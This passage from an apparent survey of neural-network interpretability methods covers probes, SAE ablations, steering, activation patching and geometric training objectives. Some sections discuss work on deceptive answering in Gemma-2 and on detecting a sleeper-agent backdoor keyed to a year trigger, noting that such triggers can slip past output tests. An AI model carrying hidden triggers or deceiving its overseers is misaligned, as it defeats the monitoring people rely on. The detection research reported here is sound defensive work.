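Researchers often train a probe at each layer and assume the model handles the property at the layer where accuracy is highest. This method fails if the probe is accurate at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models trained on both images and text use visual information to answer text-only spatial questions. It compares two tasks: following directions to see whether a path returns to its start,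 and evaluating logical expressions made of "True", "False", "and" and "or".

In Chameleon-7B, a probe distinguished a navigation task from a logical-expression task with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. The tasks use different words, so the probe did not need information about spatial reasoning. The researchers then computed the direction pointing from the average visual-token embedding to the average text-token embedding and removed it from the activations one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points.

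The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report a baseline of 41.2% for this model on navigation questions, which have two possible answers, so the intervention took its accuracy far below chance. Some of the drop may come from replies that were no longer in a valid format. But the intervention did not affect the logical questions in the same way, and random directions did not reproduce the effect, so a general breakdown is unlikely.

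A narrower probe, which used only the activation's position along the visual–text direction, located the effect better but still imprecisely. Its accuracy was 100% at layer 5, averaged 98% over layers 7 to 15, and fell to 68% in the second half of the network. The accuracies in layers 7 to 15 were too close to that of layer 5 to single it out. In a second model, BAGEL, a similar probe reached 73% accuracy in the pathway the model uses for understanding images, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

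To check that the activations contained spatial information and not just vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the navigation task alone. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a probe was 84% accurate at telling whether the path ended ahead of or behind its start, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. This result is better evidence than the perfect score that the activations contained spatial information.

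### Taking a truth probe apart

The experiments so far compare whole directions, tokens or layers. Tiwari and colleagues looked for a mismatch within a single probe that does point to something the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and took its activations at layer 20, just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe, an existing one whose direction comes from a regression with no regularization penalty to choose, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

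They then decomposed the activations with an SAE of 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active with strength fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features first by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. They then ranked them by the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in fᵢ would alter the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. These overlaps are far larger than the 0.02 and 2.44 expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not the ones the output was most sensitive to.

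Next they deleted sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. "Shared" features ranked highly for both the probe and the gradient, while "probe-only" features ranked highly only for the probe. Deleting shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting an equal number of probe-only features changed 6%, and random features 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, probe-only features 8.5%, and random features 1.0%. The table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features in each set.

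| Features deleted | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as deleting the shared ones, but changed half as many answers. The alignment w · dᵢ leaves out how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. Choosing features by their contribution, which is alignment times activity, gave the set with the largest effect on the answers.

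Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model's output depended on information along that direction. But the angle between a feature and the probe failed to identify which features produced this effect.

It is less clear that the model used these features to judge truth. In one test on 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12%) than "False" ones (4%). This pattern would appear whether the features represented truth or just made the model more likely to answer "True". The study also covers only one model, one layer and one SAE.

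### Correct probes and wrong answers

Sometimes a probe recovers the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the answer but loses it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why this does not follow. Let Z be the correct answer, R the model's final activation, S its scores for the possible answers and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and no calculation can add information about Z, so

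H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

Here H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains after making the best possible use of R. A gap between the first two terms would mean information about Z was lost between the activation and the scores. A gap between the last two arises when the scores contain more information about Z than the single chosen answer does.

In Ravulapalli and Chadha's example, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the representation R equals Z, and the scores for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1, while a probe on R is always right. Z can also be recovered exactly from the second score, so the information is lost only when the model picks the higher-scoring answer. The uncertainty about Z is 0 bits given R, 0 bits given the scores and 1 bit given the answer. Adding 1.5 to the second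 score would make every answer correct.

A fair test therefore compares a probe on the activation with one on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, a small language model with public copies from many stages of training. Each prompt paired six names with one-word tasks, added distracting text and asked for one name's task. On the 193 test prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the two probes did not differ significantly in average log loss (difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.179 to 0.162).

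This test could easily have missed a real loss of information. The probe on the final activation was right on 14.0% of these prompts and the probe on the scores on 18.1%, while guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give 16.7%. Both probes had only 20 training examples per task and were tested on new wording. In a separate experiment with the same model, a probe at a layer chosen in advance recovered the right task on 95.3% of the failures. The information was clearly in the network, but the comparison could not show where the model stopped using it.

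Ravulapalli and Chadha also report a case closer to their theoretical example. Six models tracked the value of a variable through short Python programs, and probes often recovered the right value when a model's answer was wrong. But no probe did better than the model's own scores. In 29% to 41% of the errors, the value the probe found was the model's second choice.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compared a linear probe with a model's answers to questions about whether one thing causes another. They asked each question in both directions and kept the two versions together when splitting the data, so the probe was never trained on one and tested on the other. They conclude that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in a yes-or-no answer. But a model might answer "yes" to both versions and still give "yes" a higher score for the correct one. Comparing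 the probe with the scores as well as the answers would reveal this.

### Detection and prediction

For some purposes, it does not matter whether the model uses what a probe finds. A warning system only has to give high scores before or during harmful behaviour and low ones otherwise, and a correlated signal can do that. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in its input. Other researchers built a detector without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They took the average activation for exchanges in which the model admitted doing something dangerous and subtracted the average for exchanges in which it denied it. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction identified the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%.

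The detector probably worked because the trigger moved the activations so far that many directions would have separated the two groups. Any of those directions would be enough for detection, so the detector's success does not identify the mechanism behind the harmful behaviour. Harmful tendencies that arise in ordinary training might also leave a weaker trace than this backdoor, which the researchers created deliberately.

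A probe that relies on a correlation is useful only while the correlation lasts. In the example of two equal features, a probe on b would be perfect in every test drawn from the original data. Once a and b became independent, it would do no better than guessing, while the network's output would still follow a. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder failure on longer and more deeply nested strings of brackets. Their probes still tended to rank depth and distance in the right order, but the predicted values were worse than always guessing the average, even though the model remained over 99% accurate.

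Further training can also make a probe outdated, even if nobody trains the model against the probe's score. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a probe to a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the probe fixed while the model's developers trained the model to write code. The probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When they refitted it at each stage, accuracy fell only to 79.2%, so roughly half of the loss came from using an old probe on a changed model.

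The new data should also match the conditions of use, including how rare the target is. Suppose a probe detects 99% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a million replies will produce 99 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. People could still use this probe to select replies for closer review, but a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies would have made it look reliable enough to use without that review.

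## How can changing activations and watching the output test a geometric claim?

Suppose a direction in a language model's activations separates the prompts the model refuses from the ones it answers. Then the activation h predicts refusal, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y records whether the model refuses. The claim that the direction controls refusal is instead about p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal after someone replaces h with h′. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses this example to argue that a claim about control needs evidence from interventions.

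### The cross-check

Suppose the claim is that a direction d represents Paris as opposed to Tokyo. A researcher can check it in five steps:

1. State in advance which output should change, which way, and on which inputs. Here, moving along d should raise log p(Paris) − log p(Tokyo) on neutral prompts.
2. Change the activation along d by a stated amount. Typical activation lengths differ between models, so it helps to use a fixed fraction c of the length: h′ = h + c‖h‖d, where d has length 1.
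3. Make changes of the same size in random directions.
4. Measure side effects as well as the intended change, for instance by checking how far the model's predictions move on unrelated prompts.
5. Repeat the test on new inputs that played no part in choosing d, c or the layer.

The fractional scale and the contrast between Paris and Tokyo come from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which also requires that steering along a direction for Tokyo reverse the effect.

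Random directions are a weak control on their own. In Quemy's experiment on GPT-2, pushing activations along random directions changed the predictions about a tenth as much as pushing them along the directions that the output was most sensitive to. A direction could therefore change the output more than random ones do just because the output is sensitive to it, whatever it represents.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stronger controls to test contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between a model's average activations on examples with and without some behaviour. The controls are random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb the predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Over 109 settings, CAA moved the behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on new inputs,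 while all three controls stayed near zero. Each control had only 20 sampled directions per setting, but the average difference is clear. The paper cautions that the direction need not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

Ablations also need a matched control. Ten strongly active SAE features make up more of an activation than ten weakly active ones, so deleting the same number of each is not a fair comparison. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds randomly chosen features to its control set until deleting them removes a vector about as long as the one removed with the tested features.

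Tests on new inputs should include new answer formats. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length and found a standardised effect of 4.94 with the original encoding of the answers. When the encoding was reversed, the average effect was zero. A vector that carried only the answer's meaning, or only a preference for one symbol, should still have had a large effect, either positive or negative. The zero may mean that the two influences cancelled out. Testing more prompts in the original format would not have revealed this.

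### Activations outside the natural range

We can learn from an intervention how a model normally works only if it puts the model in a state that could normally occur. Patching often doesn't. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that the only convex shapes for which patching always stays inside are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

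Grant and colleagues also compared language models' natural activations with activations altered by three methods. The first adds a difference between average activations, and the second replaces activations with an SAE's reconstructions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new coordinates in which one block holds a chosen variable, then swaps that block between runs. The comparison used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger between altered and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations.

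Such a departure, or divergence, can be harmless. For example, it can lie along a direction that the next layer's weights ignore. Or if the output depends only on a coordinate's sign, changing the coordinate from 3 to 1 won't affect the output, even though it may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it can undermine the conclusion. In one of their examples, a network decides by the sign of

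y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ = h₂ on every natural input. These two coordinates cancel, so the decision really depends on h₃ and h₄. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. If we copy only h₂ from the second into the first, we get (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision has switched to match the source, which seems to confirm that h₂ determines it. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

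Their main example does not need it. A layer of four neurons feeds three ReLU neurons, whose values are

- ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
- ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
- ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network adds the three values and answers "class A" if the total is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

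| Activation | Values of the three ReLU neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works on both class-B activations, so it would score perfectly on an output test. But in the first case, the answer changes only because the third neuron becomes active, and that neuron is inactive for every natural activation. The intervention has activated a dormant pathway instead of the one the network uses to recognise class A.

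The dormant pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, whose score is the third neuron's value plus a context value v, minus 1. Class B has a constant score of 0.25. On natural activations the third neuron's value is zero, so the network can output C only if v exceeds 1.25. After the intervention on the first class-B activation, it outputs C whenever v exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only values of v below 0.75 would see only the expected answer.

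One proposed safeguard is to move an altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations before running the rest of the network. This moves both altered activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three neurons are inactive, and the answer no longer changes. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original change. However, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the average of the two natural class-A activations, and the network does not assign it to class A, so a point between natural activations may itself be unnatural. The safeguard also cancels the change in the second case, which used a neuron that is normally active for class A.

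### A corrective loss

Grant and colleagues' main remedy is to train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. DAS normally learns its coordinates by maximising the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. They add a counterfactual latent loss,

L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

where ĥ is the altered activation and h* is the average of natural activations that already have the variable values the swap is meant to produce. If a swap should change "Monday" to "Friday" and leave the rest of the problem alone, h* comes from real examples of that problem with "Friday".

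Adding this loss with a small weight kept swaps in a 7-billion-parameter language model closer to natural activations without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic network, Grant and colleagues trained the coordinates with a version of the new loss alone. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 99.7% to 99.9%. They also trained the coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another. Divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes, and accuracy tended to be lower when divergence was higher.

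The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. It also uses an average as its target, which would be a poor choice in the three-neuron example. This wasn't a problem for the synthetic data because each class formed a single cluster.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a follow-up on detecting the pernicious cases, notes that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Researchers therefore have no labeled examples for testing a detector. Measuring how far activations are from their natural range cannot separate the two kinds of divergence either.

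A well-chosen control can still rule out some explanations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations in Gemma 3 to find where the model stores the confidence it later reports. At layer 25, patching one token position restored 24.3% of the original confidence, while patching the next position restored none (−1.4%). Activations at both positions had a cosine of 0.999 with their original values, so a general disturbance cannot explain the difference. The high cosine is weak evidence that the patches changed little, because most pairs of natural activations also had cosines above 0.997. The comparison between positions is better evidence, although a dormant pathway, which the model does not normally use, could still exist at only one of them.

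Interventions can also miss a real dependence. If two neurons always hold the same positive value and the network uses the larger of the two, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output. Only deleting both reveals that the output depends on them.

### Manifold steering

Some interventions may fail because researchers assume the wrong geometry. Steering usually moves an activation in a straight line, but activations for related concepts can lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The activations at layer 28 formed a loop, with the days in order.

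To fit the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. This gave seven points, one for each day. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through all seven points and joined its ends. They fitted a second curve to the model's average output probabilities, after taking square roots so that ordinary distances would reflect differences between distributions. They used the same method for the months of the year, but fitted open curves for letters and ages.

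If the activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, and no natural activation lies at that midpoint. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activations with 50 points along each kind of path. Probability shifted smoothly from one day to the next along the curved path, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight one. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the answers in some tasks.

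The unnaturalness of each path is the average distance between the model's output distribution p and the nearest distribution q on the output curve, where distance is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). Lower values mean more natural outputs. The table also shows how closely distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Unnaturalness, curved path | Unnaturalness, straight path |
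|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved paths were 2.8 times as natural as the straight ones. Both kinds of path start and end at the same activations, so the improvement is in the points between. This matters for steering a model part of the way, but not for simply changing "Monday" to "Thursday".

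Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than straight lines did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages). Limiting the search to the first 32 of the 64 components used to fit the activation curve made a match more likely, but the search did not optimize for closeness to that curve.

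The evidence is less independent for a small video model that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car climbs out of a valley. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the "behaviour" curve, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the behaviour, a probability for each position of the car, from the distances between the same activations and the average activation for each position, so some agreement was built in. The frames the model generated are a better test. The car moved smoothly in them when the activations followed the curved path, but was blurred or in an ambiguous place when they followed the straight one.

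The language tasks have a known order and a one-token answer. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so its activations should already resemble the output. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested concepts such as refusal, which have no obvious order and affect whole replies.

Curvature also matters more for some concepts than others. *PersonaManifold* (2026) found that curved and straight paths between a model's characters nearly coincided where the surface was locally flat. The ratio of the curved distance to the straight one indicates when following the curve is worth the extra work. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labelled averages and a known order. Its method reliably reached the target answer in four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than the alternatives only when there were few possible answers.

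### The Fisher metric

Instead of fitting a surface to the activations, we can measure a change by how far it moves the output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/p′), where p and p′ are the next-token probabilities before and after the change. It is 0 if they are identical. For a small change δ to an activation,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ.

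The matrix J describes how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final activation. The Fisher information, H, describes how a small change in the final activation alters the output probabilities. Together they give G, the Fisher metric at the chosen layer, which measures how much a small change in any direction at that layer alters the output probabilities.

Let q be the direction in which a concept's score rises fastest, so that a step δ raises the score by about q · δ. The cheapest step that raises it by ρ is

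δ* = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

For example, let G = diag(1, 100), so that a step along the second coordinate disturbs the output 100 times as much as an equal step along the first. Let q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. Under the ordinary metric, which weights all directions equally, the smallest step that raises the concept's score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), straight along q. It disturbs the output by ½(0.25 + 25) = 12.625. Of all the steps that raise the score by 1, the one that disturbs the output least is about (0.990, 0.0099), with a disturbance of 0.495. The ordinary step disturbs the output 25.5 times as much.

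Wang and colleagues derive a general formula for the cost of using a proxy metric M in place of G, relative to the optimum:

R = (qᵀM⁻¹GM⁻¹q)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀM⁻¹q)².

With the ordinary metric, M is the identity matrix, and in the example R = 101 × 1.01 / 4 = 25.5. If the weights on different directions range from a to b, R cannot exceed (a + b)² / 4ab. With a = 1 and b = 100, that limit is also 25.5, so q = (1, 1) is the worst case. With q = (1, 0), both metrics give the same step and R is 1. A metric can therefore be badly wrong about the space as a whole and still give the right direction for a particular concept.

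The Fisher metric also resolves gauge freedom, because G changes with the coordinates so that δᵀGδ stays the same. Moving along a coordinate that doesn't affect the readout adds nothing to δᵀGδ. These properties come from including the readout in the metric, so it doesn't describe the activations alone. It also applies only near one activation, and Wang and colleagues recompute or approximate it as they steer.

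The experiments compared FishBack with other steering methods on three changes to verbs: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered with each method until the new form reached a chosen probability, then measured the KL divergence among all the other tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the median divergence was 1.42 times as high with CAA as with FishBack, and 2.0 to 6.5 times as high with four other methods. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the ratios ranged from 1.8 to 3.6. These comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the target probability, and FishBack reached only about 70% of its targets on Qwen.

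To isolate the effect of the metric, Wang and colleagues replaced G with the identity matrix and kept the rest of the procedure. The median divergence rose by a factor of 1.30 in GPT-2, 1.79 in Llama and 2.45 in Qwen. Using G therefore helps, but much less than the theory allows. In GPT-2, the divergence G predicts for a step in the most sensitive direction was about 50 million times that for an equally long step in the least sensitive one, which puts the limit on R above 10 million. The concepts were evidently far from the worst case, and the steps were too large for the approximation to hold exactly. FishBack also departs from the optimal step by fixing the share of each step that points along q, so that the concept's score keeps rising.

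At the deepest layers tested in Llama and Qwen, the gain over the ordinary metric was no longer statistically significant. The theory predicts a smaller gain there, because the size of the output change depended less on the direction in which activations were moved. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, and the size of its output changes still varied greatly between directions at every layer.

### Geometric overlap and patching across languages

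A direct way to assess a similarity score is to intervene on the same layers and report both results. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) reports both for five language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model attempted school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that the model solved in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 per model.

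At each layer, they trained two SAEs. One was trained only to reconstruct the activations, and the other was also rewarded for giving the same problem similar features in different languages. They measured geometric similarity with CKA on the SAE features. For the intervention, they found the features active in both languages of a pair, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and measured the resulting KL divergence in the next-token probabilities. They subtracted the divergence caused by patching within one language and divided by the number of shared features. A low score means the features are interchangeable.

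| Model | Average rise in CKA with the second SAE | Layers where patching caused less disruption per feature | Active features shared in the first SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.19 | 11 of 11 | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 14 of 14 | 13–51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 7 of 17 | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.24 | 7 of 20 | 1–17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.33 | 0 of 16 | 87–96% |

CKA rose at nearly every layer, but patching improved at only 39 of the 78. Llama had the largest rise in CKA, yet patching improved at fewer than half of its layers. The language models were the same in both conditions, so the rise in CKA came entirely from the new SAEs.

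Gemma shows the clearest mismatch between feature overlap and patching results. With the first SAEs, languages already shared about 90% of active features, but swapping those features' values changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. With the second SAEs, the number of shared features hardly changed, but patching became more disruptive at every layer. Bogdanov and Huang note that Gemma shares about 90% of its features regardless of the problem, so the overlap is little evidence of whether two texts contain the same reasoning.

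The successes in Qwen need some qualification, because dividing the total disruption by the number of shared features can make an SAE look better just for sharing more of them. At layer 30 of Qwen3-4B, the disruption per feature fell slightly, from 0.0050 to 0.0048, and Bogdanov and Huang count this as an improvement. But the number of shared features rose from about 47 to 71, so the total disruption rose from about 0.24 to 0.34. The total rose at 6 of the 25 Qwen layers and fell at the other 19, so the improvement in Qwen is mostly real.

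Two controls support the patching test. One swaps in values from a different problem, and the other shuffles the values among the shared features. Both should cause more disruption than using values from the same problem in another language, and they did in 25 of 28 comparisons. One of the three exceptions came from the ordinary SAE for Gemma, where values from a different problem caused slightly less disruption than values from the same one.

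### What output tests miss

Output tests cover only the inputs tried. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. A sleeper agent that misbehaves when the year is 2024 could pass any number of tests set in other years. Intervention experiments have the same limitation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that interventions that work on a benchmark frequently fail when the inputs change.

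Two networks can give the same outputs for different reasons. Kumar and colleagues' two networks drew the same skull, but changing their weights had very different effects. Output tests cannot distinguish a network that uses feature a from one that uses feature b if a and b are equal on every test input. Changing only a inside each network would distinguish them, but it would also create a combination of a and b that the test inputs never produce, which could activate a dormant pathway.

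When there are natural inputs on which a and b differ, finding them is a better solution. Geometry can help with the search. If labelled examples distinguish the two features, a researcher can fit a probe to each and search a large collection of inputs for cases where the probes disagree. Running the unmodified networks on those inputs tests the difference without artificial activations.

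## What happens when training targets the geometry itself?

The interventions described so far change a network's activations but not its weights. Researchers can also train the weights to give the activations a chosen geometry. Some weight changes that produce this geometry leave the network's outputs unchanged. In 2026, researchers reported that one geometric objective had no effect on language models' performance, while another taught a language model a task about as well as training on the answers did.

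### Low CKA as an objective

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) wanted networks to learn more from the same data. A network tends to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, such as the grass in photos of cows, and ignore the rest. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks whose features or predictions are combined. An ensemble helps most when its members have learned different things.

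Yunis first tried to make the ensemble members differ by constraining their weights. Each new network had to keep its weights at right angles to the main directions in the earlier networks' weights. This worked on a toy task where every image paired a digit with a photograph and either half predicted the label. Ordinary networks used only the digit, but after many rounds the new networks relied heavily on the photograph. In larger image classifiers, the constraint made almost no difference, and CKA between members was about as high as in an ensemble whose members differed only in their random seeds. Yunis suspects that the networks had relearned the same features in different neurons.

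Reordering neurons does not change CKA, so Yunis made CKA itself part of the loss. The first member trains normally. Each later member i minimises

L = L_task + γ × (1/N) Σₗ CKA(Xₗ⁽ⁱ⁾, Xₗ⁽ʲ⁾),

where j is an earlier member chosen at random for each batch, the sum runs over N chosen layers, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the image experiment, the members learned to classify photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Yunis then fitted a linear classifier to their combined features to sort images from a new dataset, CIFAR-100, into 100 classes. Accuracy was 0.251 for a single network four times as wide, 0.298 for the random ensemble and 0.357 for the ensemble trained to have low CKA. Yunis reports the best result across many choices of γ and layers, which slightly favours the CKA ensemble. But its gain of 0.059 over the random ensemble is about 15 times the standard deviation between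 runs, so this selection is unlikely to explain it.

The language experiment used small transformers trained on simple stories. Yunis averaged the predictions of six models and measured the cross-entropy of that average on Simple English Wikipedia (lower is better). When CKA didn't help, Yunis tried several variants of it, then several objectives that used the models' outputs.

| Objective added for later members | Cross-entropy |
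|---|---|
| None (random ensemble) | 7.68 |
| Low CKA between whole sequences | 7.69 |
| Low CKA for the most similar pair of layers only | 7.71 |
| Low CKA after averaging over tokens | 7.72 |
| Low CKA between individual tokens | 7.69 |
| Low CKA after a random projection to fewer dimensions | 7.71 |
| Different output probabilities (two versions) | 7.69 |
| Different probability for the correct token | 7.66 |
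| More weight on tokens an earlier member got wrong (two versions) | 7.65–7.66 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier member was unsure of (two versions) | 7.65 |

Yunis found no significant improvement from any of these objectives, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.05. The variants of CKA addressed particular loopholes. For example, a batch contained only 64 sequences, each described by almost 200,000 numbers, so a model might have lowered CKA just by moving information between tokens. Averaging over tokens or comparing them individually should have made that harder.

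### CKA between gradients

A network can lower CKA without changing its outputs, which is the causal kind of Goodhart effect. Suppose two networks classify four inputs by the sign of f₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1), and the first network's layer contains only f₂. The second network's layer contains f₂ and a second neuron with activations 10f₁, where f₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1), but the readout gives that second neuron a weight of 0. The networks give identical outputs, yet CKA between the two layers is 1/√(10⁴ + 1), or about 0.01.

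Yunis looked for something like this by computing CKA between gradients as well as activations. The gradient of the task loss at a layer measures how much the loss would change if each entry of the activation changed slightly, so it depends on the readout. In the example, the extra neuron's gradient is 0 and the other neuron's gradient is the same in both networks, so CKA between the gradients is 1.

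In the image classifiers, training for low CKA made both the activations and the gradients less similar. In the language models, it made the activations less similar, but CKA between the gradients stayed high. Yunis concludes that the language models had met the objective without really changing their predictions.

High gradient similarity is only indirect evidence for that conclusion, although the conclusion is plausible. The gradient with respect to a model's output scores is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Suppose two models each give the correct token a probability of 0.1 and spread the other 0.9 evenly over nine wrong tokens, with no wrong token in common. Their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, because the correct token's entry is −0.9 in both and the other entries are much smaller. Next tokens are often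 hard to predict, so this shared entry could keep gradient similarity high in language models even when their predictions differ. Comparing the output probabilities directly would avoid this problem.

Yunis needed low CKA to produce different predictions, and different predictions to produce a better ensemble. The gradients suggest that the first step failed. But the objectives in the table that trained directly for different outputs did not help either, so a geometric measure that tracked the outputs perfectly might also have failed. Yunis suggests that these output objectives cannot distinguish different predictions that are right from those that are wrong.

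The two experiments also used different tests. The image test fitted a linear classifier to the features, which can use information that the original networks' readouts ignore, such as f₁ in the example, while the language test averaged the models' predictions, which cannot recover that information. Low CKA may therefore have helped with images partly because the test allowed a new readout. Fitting new classifiers to the language models' features would help to separate the effect of the test from the effect of the task.

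### Months on circles

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) chose a much more specific target. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier research had found that the model answers by ordinary addition. June is 6, and adding 4 gives 10, which is October. The model represents these numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. On a circle with period 2, the position shows whether the number is odd or even.

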